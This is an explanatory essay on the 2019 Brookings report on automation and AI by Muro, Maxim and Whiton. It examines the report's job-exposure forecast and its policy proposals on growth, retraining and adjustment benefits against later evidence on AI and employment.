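# The policy agenda of the 2019 Brookings automation report by Mark Muro, Robert Maxim and Jacob Whiton

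## The 2019 forecast and the case for adopting technology faster

In January 2019 the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, published *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Mark Muro, Robert Maxim and Jacob Whiton on how automation had changed American jobs since 1980 and might change them by 2030. Most of the report measures which occupations, groups of workers and parts of the country do work that machines could take over. It then sets out a five-part policy agenda addressed to employers and governments at every level.

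Muro, Maxim and Whiton signed the whole report jointly and did not say who wrote what. The agenda is therefore as much Maxim's as anyone's, and no proposal is known to be Maxim's alone. Muro, the policy director of Brookings' Metropolitan Policy Program, presented the work in the Brookings podcast *How automation and AI are redefining work* (2019), whose host introduced Maxim and Whiton as co-authors. The report recommends wider adoption of technology, and the program's funders included Microsoft and Bank of America, though Brookings states that the conclusions are the authors' own.

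### What the forecast measures

The forecast is based on the tasks that make up each job. In the early 2000s the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed studying automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, only some of which a machine can do. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, rated more than 800 occupations by the share of their current tasks that could be done with technology already demonstrated. Muro and colleagues applied those ratings to employment figures for states, metropolitan areas and counties.

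An occupation's automation exposure is the share of its tasks that a machine could do. It was 87 percent for payroll clerks, 91 percent for food preparation workers and 100 percent for packaging machine operators. As Muro pointed out in the podcast, even 100 percent exposure does not predict that a job will disappear.

Muro and colleagues called exposure above 70 percent "high". About a quarter of US employment, 36 million jobs in 2016, fell in that band. Another 52 million jobs had medium exposure and 57 million had low exposure. The high band held mostly routine work in offices, factories, transportation and food preparation. Average exposure also differed between groups of workers:

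| Basis of comparison | Higher exposure | Lower exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Education the job requires | Less than a bachelor's degree, 55% | Bachelor's degree, 24% |
| Age | 16 to 24, 49% | 25 to 54, 40% |
| Sex | Men, 43% | Women, 40% |
| Race and ethnicity | Hispanic, 47%; American Indian, 45%; Black, 44% | White, 40%; Asian, 39% |

These gaps arise because different groups hold different jobs. Workers under 25 made up about 9 percent of the workforce but 29 percent of the people preparing and serving food. Men held most of the jobs in production, transportation and construction. Education made the largest difference, although Muro, Maxim and Whiton added that AI might begin to affect better-paid, non-routine work, as later research on AI exposure found.

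Muro, Maxim and Whiton called their figures an upper bound, perhaps an extreme one, because the figures describe what is technically possible. McKinsey did not expect full adoption before 2065. They also described the 70 percent threshold as "mostly arbitrary" and reported that their statistical tests pointed to a threshold between 75 and 85 percent, which would have lowered the headline figure of one quarter.

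The forecast's largest gap is new work, which the method cannot count because it rates only the tasks of existing jobs. Occupations with new job titles accounted for about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. The 36 million figure therefore does not estimate job losses or predict total employment in 2030. Muro, Maxim and Whiton had to rely on history and theory for their view that there would still be enough work. The US economy added a net 54 million jobs between 1980 and 2016 as computers spread throughout it, but jobs and pay both grew most slowly in occupations in the middle of the wage scale.

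### Five agendas

The agenda's five goals for the country are to embrace growth and technology, promote constant learning, ease workers' adjustment to new jobs, reduce hardship and help hard-hit places. The measures to reduce hardship are for people who end up in low-wage service work despite the other efforts. The earned income tax credit supplements low earners' wages through the tax system. Muro and colleagues would enlarge it, especially for workers without children, and pay it monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. They also want paid sick and family leave for all workers, and portable benefits that belong to the worker and that every employer pays into according to the work done.

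### Why not slow the machines down?

The agenda on growth and technology comes first because the other four assume that there are jobs to move into. Muro and colleagues tell leaders not to curb automation, though they acknowledge that doing so might look like the natural response to their forecast. Automation raises productivity, or output per worker. In their view, higher productivity makes rising living standards possible and creates demand for the work that machines do not do.

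They took this reasoning from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who separate two effects of automation. The displacement effect is that when a machine takes over a task, the producer needs fewer people for the same output. The productivity effect is that the machine also lowers costs, so prices can fall, customers buy more, and the producer needs more people for the tasks still done by hand. Whether the number of jobs rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

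If a firm with 100 workers automates enough of its work to need 30 percent less labor per unit of output, it can produce its old output with 70 workers. If output grows by 20 percent, it needs 70 × 1.2 = 84. It needs 100 again only if output grows by 100/70 − 1, or about 43 percent. If automation cuts labor per unit by a share *s*, output must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep employment unchanged. The required growth rises faster than the cut, from 11 percent for a cut of one tenth to 100 percent for a cut of one half.

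Whether sales can grow that much depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Suppose that wages make up 60 percent of the firm's costs, that the machines cost next to nothing and that the firm passes on everything it saves. Its price then falls by 18 percent, which would have to increase sales by 43 percent to save every job. Such a strong response is possible. Muro and colleagues cite the economist James Bessen on the cloth trade of the 1800s, where mechanized looms made cloth so cheap that households bought far more of it and textile jobs increased.

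Jobs may also grow elsewhere in the economy when the firm itself shrinks. Suppose the firm with 84 workers originally had sales of $10 million and spent $6 million on wages and $4 million on supplies. Now its payroll is $5.04 million. It buys a fifth more supplies, for $4.8 million, and its customers pay $9.84 million for a fifth more goods. Of the $960,000 cut from wages, $800,000 goes to suppliers and $160,000 stays with customers, who can spend it on something else. At least part of both sums becomes someone's wages. Muro and colleagues call the extra spending of a richer society the "wealth effect", and give yoga instructors as an example of the work it supports. The 16 workers who lost their jobs won't necessarily get the new ones, which may be in another town and need other skills.

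### Full employment and public research

The example also shows how much depends on growth. Muro and colleagues say that growth is not guaranteed to offset the jobs lost, and that the past may be a poor guide because AI is so unusual. They therefore want government to push for full employment, roughly the lowest unemployment rate that an economy can sustain without rising inflation. They say the US job market had fallen short of full employment for most of the previous three decades, and that wages had stagnated as a result.

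Most of the responsibility would fall to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The authors want it to keep interest rates lower for longer, as it did in the 2010s, and want the government to appoint governors who care more about full employment than about fighting inflation. They wrote this after a decade of low inflation, and the price surge of 2021 and 2022 has made their advice harder to follow.

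Low interest rates do not help every town, so Muro, Maxim and Whiton also recommend public investment in infrastructure, affordable housing and early childhood care, with some of it directed to areas of high unemployment. They follow Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, on this point. They also suggest limiting hours and extending leave in the jobs this spending creates, so that the same money employs more people.

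Muro gave a further reason in the podcast. One might expect firms to automate most in good times, when they have money to invest, but Muro said that research finds the opposite: they speed up when profits are under pressure, and much of the displacement comes in the first year or two of a downturn. If so, a recession brings the most automation just when there are the fewest openings, and keeping the economy out of recession protects workers twice over. (A tight labor market also pushes up wages, which gives firms a reason to automate. Muro did not go into how the two pressures compare.)

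Muro and colleagues also ask for more federal research money for AI and automation, including steady civilian funding alongside existing Department of Defense spending. The research would cover robotics, digital manufacturing and general-purpose AI, as well as how people and AI systems can work together and the legal and ethical questions that follow. They would add services to help firms in lagging regions adopt new tools.

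Part of the motive for faster adoption is rivalry with China. A follow-up Brookings article the next month, *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force*, warned that losing the lead to autocratic governments would be a disaster for human rights. Muro, Maxim and Whiton hold up the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto, as a model. It had received about $100 million from the Canadian and Ontario governments and $80 million from industry.

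The report grants that workers find it harder to adapt when automation comes faster, and Muro repeated the point in the podcast. A policy of faster adoption therefore makes the other four agendas more urgent and gives government less time to carry them out.

### Automation that saves little

The most damaging objection comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, the two economists whose reasoning Muro, Maxim and Whiton borrowed. In their 2019 paper *Automation and New Tasks*, they argue that the threat to jobs and wages lies less in brilliant machines than in "so-so technologies", which replace workers but raise productivity only slightly. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* quotes Acemoglu on two examples, self-service checkouts and automated phone menus. Both save the company a little money but don't make it productive enough to want more staff or to pay them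 better.

Suppose the machines at the firm of 100 workers again replace 30 percent of the labor, worth $1.8 million in wages at the old output, but cost $1.7 million a year to run. Total costs then fall by just 1 percent. If customers respond to price as they did before, sales grow by about 1 percent and the firm keeps 71 workers instead of 84. The displacement is the same, but the productivity effect offsets almost none of it.

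The record since the Second World War suggests that the balance between displaced tasks and new ones can shift for long periods. From 1947 to 1987, new tasks for workers made up for those that machines took over, according to NBER's research digest *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the next three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. Those are largely the same decades in which Muro and colleagues found 54 million new jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account is less comforting, but both can be true, since employment can keep growing at a slower rate.

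Muro and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018) for the productivity effect, but Acemoglu and Restrepo rank the creation of new tasks as the more powerful force in labor's favor. They also raise the possibility that firms automate too much, at the expense of other technology that would raise productivity more. On this view, the advice to "embrace technology" is too broad, because it covers machines that raise productivity little, such as the checkout machine, as well as those that raise it a lot, such as the power loom. The request for research on how people and AI can work together partly meets this objection, but the call for wide adoption includes no test for telling the two kinds of machine apart.

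### Employment in AI-exposed jobs by 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Because these firms all survived the whole period and their employment grew faster than the national total, the gap between the two growth rates is more informative than either rate alone.

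There is no sign of mass job loss, which is consistent with the 2019 report. But this does not show that the productivity effect is at work, because total employment would look much the same if firms had so far automated very little.

Beginners have fared worse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where AI mostly assists the worker, employment was flat or rising, which is roughly what one would expect from Acemoglu and Restrepo's distinction.

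Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim this proves AI is the cause. The gap narrows when they take education into account, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used June to August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase that summer.

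The two results conflict less than they seem to. If a graduate cannot find a programming job and goes straight into a less exposed one, employment in programming is lower but unemployment does not rise. The household survey is also too small to track young workers in particular occupations very precisely.

In France, too, the change has come through hiring. *Generative AI*, an article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, reports that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others. Fewer contracts were ending as well, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

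The cause of the weak hiring is still disputed. The literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and includes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment there. The cause matters for the full-employment proposal because lower interest rates and public investment can help with a general shortage of openings, but would do much less for beginners whose tasks firms no longer need people to do.

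## Lifelong learning and retraining

Laid-off workers and beginners whose tasks firms have handed to AI need a way into different work. Many people who keep their jobs will need new skills as their tasks change. Muro and colleagues wrote their agenda on "constant learning" for workers in general. Its proposals cover training at work, short courses, ways to pay for both, and what schools and colleges teach.

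### Training by employers and short courses

Muro and colleagues start with employers, because firms and their staff are the first to notice that a job needs new skills. They want more companies to train current workers during their shifts, using online courses that each firm can combine to suit its needs. They cite studies showing that firms often recover the cost through higher productivity. But American firms had become less likely to offer training, partly because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

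Muro, Maxim and Whiton propose a tax credit for new training, similar to the federal credit for research and development. If a firm raises its annual training spending from $100,000 to $130,000, a 20 percent credit on the increase costs the government $6,000. A 20 percent credit on all training would cost $26,000, mostly for training the firm was already providing. Attempts to pass a federal credit had failed by 2019, though Connecticut, Georgia, Kentucky, Mississippi, Rhode Island and Virginia had their own. Even with a well-designed credit, a firm has little reason to train people whose jobs it plans to cut.

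Muro and colleagues recommend short, intensive courses, such as coding "boot camps", for people who must change employers, and they want these courses extended to fields well beyond technology. They concede that critics had faulted the industry for closures, high prices and little information on how graduates fared. Their favorite model is LaunchCode, a nonprofit in St. Louis that teaches people to code for free and then places them in apprenticeships at one of 500 partner firms.

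A short course helps only if employers value it, and most employers still screened applicants by diploma or degree. Muro and colleagues therefore wanted state and local governments to work with industry groups on skill-based hiring, in which employers judge applicants by what they can do. They also wanted "stackable" credentials, short certificates that add up to a degree.

### Learning accounts

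Lifelong learning accounts are one way to fund training that an employer does not pay for directly. The worker, the employer and sometimes the state pay into the account, which has tax advantages and stays with the worker after a change of job. Suppose the employer matches the worker's savings and the state adds half as much as the worker saves. A worker who saved $400 would get $400 from the employer and $200 from the state, for a total of $1,000 to spend on training.

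That is a generous return, but a worker who cannot spare the $400 gets nothing. Tax relief also does little for low earners, who owe little income tax. Muro and colleagues therefore propose that governments pay directly into low-income workers' accounts. Singapore gives citizens aged 25 and over a S$500 credit for approved courses without requiring them to save. The credit will pay for a short course but is hardly enough to train for a new career, and it does not replace the wages of someone who stops work to study.

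### Pell Grants for short courses

Muro and colleagues also wanted to open federal loans and Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income undergraduates, to students on short certificate courses. Until 2026, Pell Grants covered only programs of at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. In July 2025, Congress passed a law creating Workforce Pell Grants, which became available on July 1, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Workforce Pell Grants* (2026), an eligible course must last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks and include at least 150 but fewer than 600 hours of teaching.

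The size of the grant depends on the length of the course, with a maximum of $7,395 for a full year. For example, a college might define a full-time year as 26 weeks and 900 hours. A student there who qualifies for the maximum and takes a course of 11 weeks and 375 hours gets the smaller of 11/26 and 375/900 of the maximum, which is $3,081.25. Grant holders cannot also take out a federal student loan for the course. But people with a bachelor's degree, who usually cannot get an ordinary Pell Grant, can get this one if their income is low enough, which could matter if AI displaces graduates.

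The state's governor must first certify that the course suits occupations in demand, leads to a recognized credential and counts toward a further certificate or degree, which is the stackability that Muro and colleagues wanted. The US Department of Education then applies three tests:

- At least 70 percent of students complete the course.
- At least 70 percent of graduates have a job in a relevant occupation about six months later.
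- Graduates' "value-added earnings" at least equal the price of the course. These are their median yearly earnings, adjusted for local prices, minus 150 percent of the poverty line for one person ($23,940 in 2026).

The earnings test is easy to pass. A $3,000 course passes if its graduates' median earnings reach $26,940, or about $13 an hour for full-time work. The job test is harder but lacks a comparison group, so a college can pass it by admitting people who would have found such jobs anyway.

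The most direct evidence on this proposal is discouraging. From 2012 to 2017, the Education Department piloted Pell Grants for courses of 8 to 15 weeks. More people enrolled and more finished, but the evaluation did not find an association between the grants and higher employment or earnings in the medium or long term. If the new grants do better, it will probably be because their eligibility tests keep out weak courses.

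So far the tests have mainly kept the program small. Just before the launch, only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply, according to NPR's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* (2026). ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (2026) reported that by the end of August the department had approved a course for emergency medical technicians in Iowa and one for medical assistants in Indiana, and that dozens more were waiting. Dey's *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training* (2026) reported that at least five Texas colleges had approval by mid-October, among the first in the country. Pennsylvania had approved only two of 40 submissions, according to a tracker cited by EdNC, a North Carolina education news site.

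Many states struggle to track completion and job placement, and a course must have met all the requirements for a year before it can qualify. Robert Kelchen, who studies higher education at the University of Tennessee, told ABC News that a slow start was good because it gave officials time to keep out fly-by-night courses. The program will be modest even at full size. The department expects about 190,000 recipients a year and a cost of $3.2 billion over ten years, or roughly $1,700 per recipient. Ordinary Pell Grants went to about 7.5 million students in 2025 and cost almost $40 billion.

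### Randomized trials of earlier programs

Most evidence on public training has the same weakness as the 70 percent job test. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who do not, or may have been about to find work anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning training at random. Two large trials, both run before the current wave of AI, tested the forerunners of today's main federal training program.

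Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, summarizes both evaluations. The first ran from 1987 to 1992 and tested the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a federally funded program that local organizations delivered to disadvantaged people. Jacobs reports no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and says any gains were mostly short-lived. The evaluators themselves were less negative. Howard Bloom and colleagues reported in 1997 that adults made modest gains over 30 months, while young people did not.

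The second trial tested the Workforce Investment Act, the 1998 law that replaced JTPA. Intensive one-on-one counseling raised employment and earnings. Training did not raise them in the 30 months after people enrolled, though Jacobs calls the evidence inconclusive. Thirty months may also be too short to show a gain, since trainees give up earnings during the course and need time to make them back.

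The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) replaced the Workforce Investment Act in 2014 and now funds most federal training. Its two main streams for adults spend $500 million a year on about 200,000 training vouchers, or $2,500 each. That is probably too little to move people into new careers often. Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at Brookings, has called retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention", according to a column in the Miami Herald.

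### Two studies of the same program

No one has run a comparable trial of retraining for workers displaced by AI. The two closest studies use WIOA records and appear to disagree.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people who took occupational training between 2012 and 2024. It matched each trainee to a similar worker who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised quarterly earnings by about $1,000 before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. Most of the improvement came from moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

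A gain of $3,000 a quarter is very large for people who had been earning around $40,000 a year, according to the August 2025 version of the paper. The result calls for caution, partly because caseworkers decide who gets training. Hyman and colleagues see this as a strength because entry then depends partly on which caseworker someone meets. But caseworkers may also pick the applicants who seem most likely to succeed, for reasons that aren't recorded. The trainees had also lost their jobs for many different reasons. Karen Ni, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that AI might have displaced some of them, but that others might have lost their jobs when, for example, a regional office closed.

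In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) studied about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA services, covering nearly everyone who had used them. Only about 4.5 percent of these periods included any formal training. They scored each outcome on an index from −1 to 1 and counted any score above zero as a success. Half of the score is the change in the worker's pay, a quarter is the change in the job's routine mental work, and a quarter is the change in its routine manual work.

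By this measure, 61 percent of trainees succeeded, against 58 percent of everyone else, mostly because their pay rose. Of all participants with usable records, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the program rarely moves people into work that is harder to automate. Their figures are slightly more favorable to training than that conclusion, since 39 percent of trainees moved to jobs with less routine mental work, compared with 22 percent of the others. The most common job after training was truck driving, at 16 percent, although the 2019 report listed transportation among the fields most exposed to automation.

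Apprenticeships and courses designed for a particular employer did well, each with a 71 percent success rate. Job-readiness training had a 73 percent rate, but based on few records. These results support Muro and colleagues' preference for training tied to employers. However, apprentices' pay rose more often than that of people who had no training, but by no more on average, and their new work was just as routine as the old. Apprentices also made up only about 1 percent of trainees. Workforce Pell may help a little to increase their number. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Opportunities and Flexibilities for Registered Apprenticeship Sponsors to Utilize Workforce Pell* (2026) explains how the grants can pay for an apprentice's classes at an eligible college.

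The two studies ask different questions:

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Trainees | All participants, few of them trainees |
| Measure of risk | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |
| Compared with | Similar workers who got only job-search help | Mainly the same workers before the program |
| Measure of success | Extra earnings | Any improvement in pay and tasks combined |

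Whether a job change lowers a worker's risk depends heavily on how risk is measured. Hyman and colleagues count a customer service agent who becomes a truck driver as moving to less exposed work, because language models can largely do the agent's job, but the new job may be just as routine. Jacobs and Canedy chose to measure routine tasks because the tasks machines had taken over by 2023 were mostly routine. They acknowledge that a worker can move to less routine work and become more exposed to AI.

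The estimated effect of training also depends on the comparison group. Suppose a worker who normally earns $10,000 a quarter drops to $6,000 before entering the program and earns $9,000 afterwards. That is a gain of $3,000 over the quarters just before the program. If a similar worker without training recovered from $6,000 to $8,000, training accounts for only $1,000 of the gain. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the pay growth in their data is recovery of this kind.

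It may also explain why the success rate in Jacobs and Canedy's data fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, just as Hyman and colleagues' estimated gains from training peaked. Nearly everyone counted in that success rate had no training. If untrained workers were doing worse, the gap between them and trainees could widen without trainees doing much better than before.

Both studies leave out people who did not find work again, and neither has complete occupation records for most participants. Together, they suggest that people who get training through WIOA probably gain from it, but that the program trains too few people to change the kind of work its users do.

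### Three doubts about retraining for AI

Jacobs, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and studies at Oxford, doubts that better programs would be enough, first because there may be too few good jobs to train for. New technology can leave more skilled workers than skilled, decently paid jobs, at least for some years. In that case, training changes who gets the good jobs without adding to their number. Jacobs applies this even to industry-specific courses run with employers, which have "overwhelmingly positive" results. Jacobs and Canedy also cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40 percent of WIOA trainees go into low-paid support work, such as nursing assistance, with little chance of promotion.

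The objection is weaker where employers cannot fill their vacancies, because an extra nurse then adds to employment instead of taking someone else's job. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that training had the highest returns in the years when labor was scarcest, perhaps because firms became willing to consider people they would otherwise have passed over. Muro and colleagues put full employment ahead of training for much the same reason. But if AI reduces the demand for labor across many occupations at once, the returns to training will be lowest just when people most need it.

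Jacobs also doubts that everyone can retrain or wants to. A course takes time and can mean lost wages, which a family without savings may be unable to afford, and someone close to retirement has few years to earn the money back. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the success rate falls from 65 percent among people in their early twenties to 47 percent among those aged 60 to 64. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate that 6.1 million Americans work in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and where many workers are poorly placed to cope with losing a job. These occupations are mostly clerical and administrative, and they account for only 4.2 percent of the workers studied. For the rest, paid time for training and income support during a course would remove part of the obstacle.

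Nobody can say which skills will last, and this is the doubt about retraining most specific to AI. Trainers already find it hard to predict what local employers will want in a few years, and workers often retrain for jobs that machines can do just as well as their old ones. The first large federal program, which began in 1962 as a response to automation, typically trained women for clerical work, now among the occupations most exposed to AI. Still, many of those women could have had a full career before clerical work became so exposed. A course only has to lead to a job that lasts long enough to repay the cost of the training. On this view, short courses and apprenticeships are safer, because they cost less and prepare people for jobs that employers are already trying to fill. However, workers who take them may have to retrain several times.

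### Coding, digital skills and people skills

Muro and colleagues predicted that digital skills would leave a smaller share of a worker's tasks open to automation. They wanted these skills included in every college student's general education, technology minors open to students of all subjects, and computer science taught in schools, at a time when only about 40 percent of schools taught programming. Under their proposals, high schools would spend more time on statistics and less on advanced calculus, and community colleges would teach office software such as Excel and Salesforce to people in routine, low-paid jobs.

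That argument is much weaker now. By late 2026 AI systems write, test and correct much of the code that programmers used to write, and can handle many ordinary spreadsheet tasks. Boot camps prepare people for junior jobs, and the payroll data described earlier show firms hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the August 2025 version of their study, Hyman and colleagues estimated that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained about 29 percent less than those who trained for something more general, though they still gained roughly $1,040 a quarter. Some technical knowledge is still valuable, because a person who cannot read code or statistics will struggle to tell when an AI system has got them wrong.

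Muro and colleagues wrote that social skills might soon be in greater demand than narrower technical skills such as programming, and they expected health care, teaching and social services to remain human work. To build social skills, they recommended universal pre-kindergarten, projects in schools, paid internships for college students, and apprenticeships in fields such as health care and finance. Neither WIOA study measures whether a course can teach empathy or negotiation. But among the trainees in Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share working in hospitals rose from 3.8 to 7.5 percent, and registered nursing became the second most common occupation, after truck driving.

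## The universal adjustment benefit

Retraining can help displaced workers only if they get a place on a course and have enough to live on while they take it. In 2019 both depended on why the job had disappeared. People who lost work to foreign competition could apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program that began in 1962. It paid for their training and gave trainees up to 18 months of income support after their unemployment benefits ran out. Workers displaced by automation were not eligible, so they had only WIOA's career services, a small chance of training, and ordinary unemployment benefits.

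Muro and colleagues report that 12 percent of participants in WIOA's two main adult programs received training in fiscal year 2015, compared with more than half in TAA. TAA's rules probably explain part of the difference, because they provided extra income support to people in training, which gave people a reason to enroll. Low spending is another likely reason. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on active labor market policies, which move people into work rather than only supporting them. Among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only Mexico spent a smaller share.

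Muro, Maxim and Whiton proposed a universal adjustment benefit that would provide career counseling, retraining and income support to anyone whose employer cut their job, closed or moved, whatever the reason.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Presidents of both parties had proposed something similar, but Congress passed none of their plans. In 1973 Richard Nixon proposed phasing out TAA while paying more generous unemployment benefits to everyone. Bill Clinton's Reemployment Act of 1994 would have created a single program, with income support, for all displaced workers. In March 2012 Barack Obama proposed a Universal Displaced Worker program.

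In January 2017, Muro and Joseph Parilla called for a "Universal Basic Adjustment Benefit" in Brookings' *Maladjusted*, alluding to universal basic income. It would have combined job-search counseling, large cash grants for training, relocation grants and wage insurance, though they admitted that nothing of the kind would happen soon. They also complained that American programs usually help only after a plant has closed. The 2019 version makes wage insurance a separate proposal and, like those programs, begins mainly after people have lost their jobs.

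### From layoff to new job

A payroll clerk who lost a job because the employer bought new software would first meet a career counselor, who would look for skills the clerk could use in another industry and suggest growing fields that are hard to automate. Most workers had to apply for this kind of help, and many never did, so Muro and colleagues would enroll every displaced worker automatically. Counseling is cheap, and studies consistently find that it raises earnings and shortens unemployment, which fits the randomized trial of intensive counseling described earlier.

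If the clerk needed new skills, they would next train for jobs with local employers. Firms in the same industry could plan courses together, which would also make them worry less that a competitor will poach the people they train. Where no such group of firms exists, Muro and colleagues recommend courses in quantitative, digital or technical skills.

Income support is the most expensive part of the benefit. Unemployment insurance reached fewer than half of unemployed workers and replaced less than half of recipients' pay on average, and some states paid it for as little as 12 weeks. In such a state, a clerk on a two-year course would have no benefits for the last 92 weeks. Under the proposal, every state would pay at least six months of benefits, and trainees would then receive income support until their course ended, with the limit on total support set at two years or more. States would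 also raise the maximum payment and link it to the average local wage.

The clerk might find a better job in another city. TAA repaid up to $1,500 of moving costs, but a family's move can cost from $5,000 to more than $12,000. Muro and colleagues cite a Council on Foreign Relations proposal for a tax credit of up to $15,000 for workers who move more than 200 miles. The credit would be refundable, so even people who owe no income tax would receive it.

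Muro and colleagues do not estimate the benefit's total cost, name a source of funding or set a weekly payment. Employers displaced about 7.4 million workers between 2013 and 2015, or nearly 2.5 million a year. If half of each year's displaced workers trained, as in TAA, and drew $400 a week, each extra six months of support would cost very roughly $13 billion a year, and 18 months would cost about $38 billion. Many people would choose shorter courses, but a recession would add to the number who qualified. WIOA's training vouchers for adults, by comparison, cost $500 million a year.

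Some people would still struggle to find work, especially those with disabilities or long spells of unemployment. Muro and colleagues want states to subsidize jobs for them. They prefer this to the existing federal tax credit for employers because studies find that subsidized jobs programs create more new jobs and do more to get disadvantaged people hired. A state can also attach the subsidy to a particular worker and provide help such as child care.

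### The Danish model

Denmark already has a system much like this, known as flexicurity, which combines low job security with generous benefits and close help in finding work. Danes who lose their jobs register with a job center or an unemployment insurance fund, which gives them access to skills assessments and job matching. After a certain time without work, they receive an offer of training or a temporary subsidized job. They must accept it or lose some or all of their benefits. The temporary jobs tend to pay little, which encourages people to find something better themselves.

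Benefits replace up to 90 percent of previous pay for as long as two years in any three-year period, but are capped at 849 kroner a day, or about $130. For a five-day week, the cap is roughly $34,000 a year, so someone who had earned $60,000 would get about 56 percent of their previous pay.

Muro and colleagues point out that Danish unemployment stayed below 8 percent during the Great Recession, when the EU rate peaked at 10.9 percent. About 74 percent of working-age Danes had jobs, compared with 70 percent of Americans. High employment and generous support can exist together, but Denmark differs from the United States in too many ways for these figures to show that one causes the other. The American proposal would enroll displaced workers in counseling but, unlike the Danish system, would not cut the benefits of people who turn down an offer.

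### Wage insurance

About half of displaced workers who found full-time work earned less than before, and more than a quarter lost at least a fifth of their income. Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the lost pay. Muro and colleagues want it for every displaced worker. They list it among their measures to reduce hardship but say it could become part of the adjustment benefit.

TAA ran the only wage insurance program in the country. For older workers whose new jobs paid less than $50,000 a year, it covered half of the gap between old and new pay for two years, up to a total of $10,000. If a worker's pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000, the program paid half of the gap, $6,000, in the first year, but only $4,000 in the second because of the cap. The worker's income was then $42,000 in the first year, $40,000 in the second, and $36,000 after that unless the new job had brought a raise.

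Someone who stays unemployed gets nothing from wage insurance, so it rewards people for taking a job soon, even one with lower pay. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested this by comparing trade-displaced workers just above and just below the age limit. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) summarizes their results. Wage insurance made employment 8 to 17 percent more likely in the two years after displacement, before the effect faded to zero. It raised total earnings over four years by $18,000, and it brought the government more revenue than it cost. (The age limit in the study was 50. The 2019 report gives it as 55, apparently by mistake.)

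These results are encouraging, but they come from people around 50. If many younger workers would have found jobs quickly without government payments, a universal program might not cover its costs. The terms would also have to change for AI, since a $50,000 ceiling on pay in the new job would exclude many displaced professionals.

### Was TAA's flaw the aid or its reach?

The adjustment benefit borrows much of its design from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which reached few of the workers it was meant to help. Equitable Growth, a research organization in Washington, traces the problem to the program's first years. Under the 1962 law, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. None of the 26 applications filed in the first six years succeeded.

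Congress loosened the test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers who had already qualified.

Evaluations differ on how much TAA helped its participants. In 2012 the research organization Mathematica, working for the Department of Labor, compared participants with unemployed workers outside the program. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, and were slightly ahead by some measures, but they had not made up for the income they lost while training. After adding the cost of government services, Mathematica estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

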